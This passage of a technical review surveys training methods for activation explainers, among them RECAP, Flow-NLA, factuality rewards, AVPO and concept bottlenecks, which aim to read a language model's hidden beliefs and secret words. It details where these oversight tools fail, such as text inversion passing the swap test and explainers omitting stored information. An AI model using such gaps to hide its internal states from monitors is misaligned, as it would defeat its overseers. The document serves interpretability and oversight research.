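Dingeto also left the explainer unchanged and trained small subject models to make their activations more similar to the reconstructions of those activations. If the two matched, the explanation would omit little. At every strength tested, this training erased story details that probes could previously read, although the subject models predicted text as well as before. Newly fitted probes also failed, so the details were gone rather than moved to another direction. Because a reconstruction is a simplified version of the activation, the easiest way for a subject model to match it is to simplify the activation.

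### RECAP

Dingeto's third approach, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the subject model against outside targets. Linear heads read the activation at a chosen layer and predict content that the developers have designated in advance. Their loss is added to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_\phi\big(h(\theta), y\big).$$

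Here $\theta$ are the subject's parameters, $\phi$ those of the heads, $y$ the correct values of the designated content and $w$ the weight of the extra term. Training changes the subject as well as the heads, so the subject learns to keep this content in a form that a linear probe can read. The heads and the subject could adapt to each other, so Dingeto measured readability only with probes fitted after training.

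On the synthetic stories, these probes recovered all the designated content in all five runs. Language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, which corresponds to a 0.1% increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. New autoencoders trained on these subjects almost always described the designated content correctly and developed no private codes. The heads could not predict story details that the subject had not yet processed, which suggests that they preserved content without supplying the answers themselves.

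Dingeto then continued the pre-training of Pythia-160M with the same method. This time the designated content was a list of words, and the heads had to predict which words had appeared in the recent text. Balanced training gives "present" and "absent" equal weight, although most words are absent from most passages.

| Designated words | Training of the heads | Weight $w$ | Cost in nats | AUROC of a new probe |
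|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The increase of 0.010 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, and its confidence interval includes zero. With 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, which few developers would accept. When training with 512 words was unbalanced, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes could not recover any information.

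A new verbalizer benefited much less than the probes did. The words it stated were in the text 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% for a verbalizer on the ordinary model. It found 29% of the words that were present, up from 7%. A probe that found the same share of words was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer was failing to report information that its activation contained. Larger reconstructors, a direct reward for truth and explicit training on absent words did not bring the verbalizer up to the probe's accuracy.

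A perfect score here would show only accurate text inversion, because the designated content on Pythia consists of words from the input. Developers would need correct targets for a subject's beliefs to make those beliefs readable, and nobody has them in the vault scenario. Replacing the activation also barely changed the subject's behaviour, so RECAP may preserve content that the model stores but does not use. RECAP's effect fades within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless training with the heads continues at least intermittently.

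RECAP may be more useful for checking explanations than for improving them. On Pythia, a new probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, against 0.823 without RECAP.

### Flow-NLA

A different diagnosis blames the reconstruction objective. Many activations can fit the same explanation $z$, but the reconstructor gives one answer for all of them. Lek and colleagues show that, for vectors of length 1, the smallest average error it can reach is

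$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb E\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert, \qquad \mu(z)=\mathbb E[H\mid z].$$

The result depends only on $\mu(z)$, the average of the activations that fit the explanation. An explanation that narrows down the possible activations without changing their average may therefore earn no extra reward.

In one example, an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. These directions average to zero, so the best possible error without an explanation is 2. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the explanation.

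Flow-NLA, their alternative, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x = aH + b\varepsilon, \qquad a^2+b^2=1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. Suppose the true direction is right, $a$ is 0.8, $b$ is 0.6 and the noisy copy lands at (0.5, 0.5), equally close to right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The word "horizontal" eliminates up, the estimate moves to about (0.80, 0) and the error drops to 0.04. Partial information now pays.

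The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors in predicting the noise across a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E\,\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a^2}{b^2}.$$

This is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the real activation, up to a term that does not depend on the explanation. In the example, "horizontal" gains about $\log 2$ nats because it halves the number of candidates. Lek and colleagues first tried a reward that compared the real activation with samples from the reconstructor, but dropped it because the samples became less varied than real activations during training.

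The researchers compared Flow-NLA with their own reruns of the standard method. In the table, "usefulness" is how accurately a judge answers questions about the source text when shown only the explanation.

| Subject model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Usefulness | True continuation picked | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 97.6% | 1.63 |
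| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 96.6% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 96.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 96.0% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 95.4% | 0.75 |

Explanations stayed about as useful on these measures and contained fewer unsupported assertions on every model. A third measure was how well the explanation could be used to predict whether the subject would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. It rose by 2.4 points on Gemma but fell by 2.0 on Qwen and 4.0 on Apertus.

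Flow-NLA mainly stops confabulation from growing. The share of unsupported assertions stays near or below its level after the warm start, but most assertions are still unsupported. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Lek and colleagues' rerun of the released Qwen autoencoder's recipe differs from the released version by 9 points, nearly as much as its 12-point difference from Flow-NLA. They also caution against crediting the new objective with the whole effect because of differences in how they ran the models.

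The four-direction argument shows that denoising can reward additional information, but it doesn't predict this improvement, because a false phrase that helps the reconstructor would earn the reward just as well. Lek and colleagues accept that their reward may still favour unsupported wording. They considered supervising the explanations with the source text but decided against it because this would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from the activations alone.

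### A reward for factual claims

Bazzani and Mossing did add that supervision. They took autoencoders for Qwen3-8B that had finished 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of it and a group of explanations, and gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The verbalizer's reward became

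$$-\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213.$$

They chose $\beta$ so that the new term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The judge checked claims about the text against the text itself, and claims about what was coming next against the continuations. It gave no credit or penalty for claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state.

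This training change substantially raised the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text. The only clear decline was in steering sensitivity, which is how often explanations mention a concept that experimenters have added to the activations.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. One source text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder's explanation placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University. The explanation from the autoencoder supervised throughout training described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which contains no clear error but gives little useful information. Shortening the supervision to 50 rounds largely avoided the problem, with Opus's vagueness rating rising only from 3.2 to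 3.6. The rubric for the short phase also gave almost no credit to vague statements, even true ones.

Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on more concrete questions and answers and found that hallucinations at first became more common. They attribute this to the oracles making more claims that could be wrong.

### Truth about the text and reading the computation

A verbalizer could get the maximum factuality score by perfectly recovering the text and describing nothing else. A translator that correctly reported the subject's hidden suspicion would get no credit for it, and would lose points if it worded the suspicion as a claim about the text. The reward for predicting continuations is more closely tied to the subject's computation, but a verbalizer could still earn much of it just by reading the text well.

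The fall in steering sensitivity fits this worry, because an added concept is in the activation but not in the text. The experimenters added no concepts during training, so the verbalizer was never penalized for mentioning one. It may have become less likely to mention anything that the text does not support. However, Bazzani and Mossing saw no meaningful decline in recovering secret words or in the tests of knowledge that Qwen has but doesn't state. The supervision therefore made statements about the text more reliable, but there is no evidence that it improved the reading of anything else and some evidence that it slightly worsened it.

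*Faithful Activation Verbalization* presents a method, AVPO, that openly trains text inversion. An inverter reconstructs a passage of up to 64 tokens from its last activation without seeing any question, and a separate language model answers questions from the reconstruction. After ordinary training, the experimenters sample eight reconstructions per activation and score each one with

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

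$G$ and $D$ measure whether the reconstruction supports correct answers about the gist and the details, and $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers. The inverter is then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected reconstructions. With Llama-3.1-8B reading its own activations, four rounds of this training raised the average score for gist and detail from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.492 for the best competing method. Training on the preferred reconstructions alone hardly helped, so the improvement depended on contrasting them with rejected ones.

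As a side effect, the share of reconstructions with heavy repetition rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. On summaries of patients' notes, accuracy on the patient's sex also fell from 96% to 70%, the same score as without any information about the patient.

The two-stage method made up patients' names in 10% of cases, while three explainers that answer questions directly did so in 87% to 99%. It gave the right name in only 3% of cases, so it mostly left names out. Preference training does not explain the low rate of invented names, which was already 6% before that training. The rate is probably low because the inverter is not given a question about a name, so nothing prompts it to supply one. Another advantage is that users can see that the answer came from reconstructed text, which they cannot see when an explainer does the same thing internally. But the training rewards the inverter for recovering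 the input, not for reporting what the subject model concluded from it.

Other changes increase text inversion by accident. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, the average length of the longest passage it copied from the source grew from 2.8 tokens to 11.2. A version that received activations from 28 layers at a single position was better at reporting concepts added in early layers. This is only weak evidence that it reads activations better in general, because the experimenters had added the concepts at one of the layers now included in its input.

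Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether training on reconstruction gives an explainer a general skill at reading activations. They fine-tuned verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions, and these did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning on reconstruction did not reliably help, and a verbalizer taken straight after the warm start sometimes did best. Explainers first trained to reproduce the words before an activation were often just as good. After two or three million examples of that training, though, in one test they output a guess at the preceding text instead of answering the question.

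### Questions that the text should not answer

Developers can also train on questions that are hard to answer by text inversion alone. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the subject's activations on that part. Replacing the LatentQA examples with these questions raised an oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With activations from several layers, text written by the subject itself and stronger insertion of the activations, the score reached 0.435.

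This is one of the few changes that directly target simulation. However, it relies on Sonnet's judgment of what can be inferred from the text, and a capable reader can often guess how an argument will continue. In Bauer and colleagues' early comparison, a text-only copy did about as well as the oracle, so it is unclear how much the new questions forced the oracle to read the model.

They also tried rewarding good answers after the main training. Training on preferred and rejected answers was unstable and often collapsed into repetitive output. Reinforcement learning with a rubric that included the swap test improved some scores and lowered others. They blame the judge, a language model that could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with explicit criteria. The swap test also cannot rule out text inversion, because an oracle that relies on it passes the test.

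### Concept bottlenecks

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict what the explainer can see. An encoder reduces each activation $a$ to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from the list:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\big).$$

TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each position and sets the rest to zero. The encoder does not receive the question, so a leading question cannot change which concepts it selects. The decoder has no access to the original activation.

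In training, the encoder and decoder first learn together to use the concepts in 16 tokens of web text to predict the text that follows. The encoder is then frozen while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, assumes about a user. The labels come from conversations in which the subject's answers consistently reflect the assumption, so they are better evidence of the subject's state than labels that repeat an instruction.

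When the first training step used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder was about as accurate on new user attributes as a LatentQA explainer that received the full activations. Replacing the jointly trained encoder with a frozen sparse autoencoder worked poorly. The bottleneck also reduced performance on some complex tasks.

The main benefit is that a person can inspect the list of concepts behind an answer. When the subject refuses a harmful request, it usually gives the user's safety as the reason, whereas the decoder gives legal liability, and concepts related to liability are indeed active. But the decoder can still add its own reasoning. In one example, it was asked whether the subject took a user to be male, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

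The list is also long enough to encode the text. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits at each position, even ignoring their strengths, while identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. A bottleneck of this size makes simulation easier to notice but does not prevent it.

### Proposals without a training run

There seems to be no published test of training an explainer to abstain rather than confabulate, though Dingeto lists calibrated abstention among the goals for future explainers. The nearest work measures confidence after training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating whether an oracle's answer is right. It tested them on the secret-word game, in which oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. With enough labelled data, a rescaled probability of the answer word was about as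 well calibrated as a method that needed twenty generations.

Such an estimate could help an auditor discard guesses, but calibration on secret words may not carry over to questions that can be answered from the text or stored knowledge. On those questions, an oracle could give a correct answer with high confidence without reading it from the subject's activations. Abstention training would need activations known to lack the answer. Li and colleagues' invented people could provide such activations, since an ordinary subject model has no information about these people and the correct response is "I don't know."

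Discriminative losses are also still a proposal. Denamganaï suggests giving the autoencoder a second objective, which compares a true account $c_0$ of an activation with false rivals $c_1,\dots,c_K$. A typical loss of this kind is

$$L = \mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\;\gamma - s(c_0,z) + \max_k s(c_k,z)\big)\Big],$$

where $s(c,z)$ scores how well an account fits the explanation $z$. The loss reaches zero when the true account beats every rival by the margin $\gamma$. The existing objective never asks for this, and current explanations barely distinguish an account from a copy with one false claim. A small probe on the reconstructor's output did separate true explanations from superficially corrupted ones with a score of 0.903, against 0.533 for the usual comparison of angles. Denamganaï has not yet tried the probe on the harder rivals, so the reconstructor may or may not already contain the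 needed signal.

The proposal requires true explanations to train on. Denamganaï's experiments used the verbalizer's own explanations as the true ones, but training on these could teach the verbalizer to favor its own fabrications over those from other sources.

Pairs with the same text but different internal states would avoid this. Denamganaï proposes making them by adding different vectors to the subject model's activations while it reads the same transcript. So far this is a proposal for evaluation, but the pairs could also serve as training data, with the added concept as the label. The closest experiment is Tang and colleagues' interventional training, in which models learn to report their own overwritten values, though it has no separate explainer.

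Same-text pairs would also address the problem Bersia and Gaintseva found, in which oracles trained on a single subject often failed to name its secret word. When the word differs between two otherwise identical examples, an oracle can no longer lower its loss by ignoring the word. Developers would still have to check, for instance from the subject's later behaviour, that the added vector changed what the subject represents. They would also have to check that the explainer had not merely learned to recognize artificial vectors.
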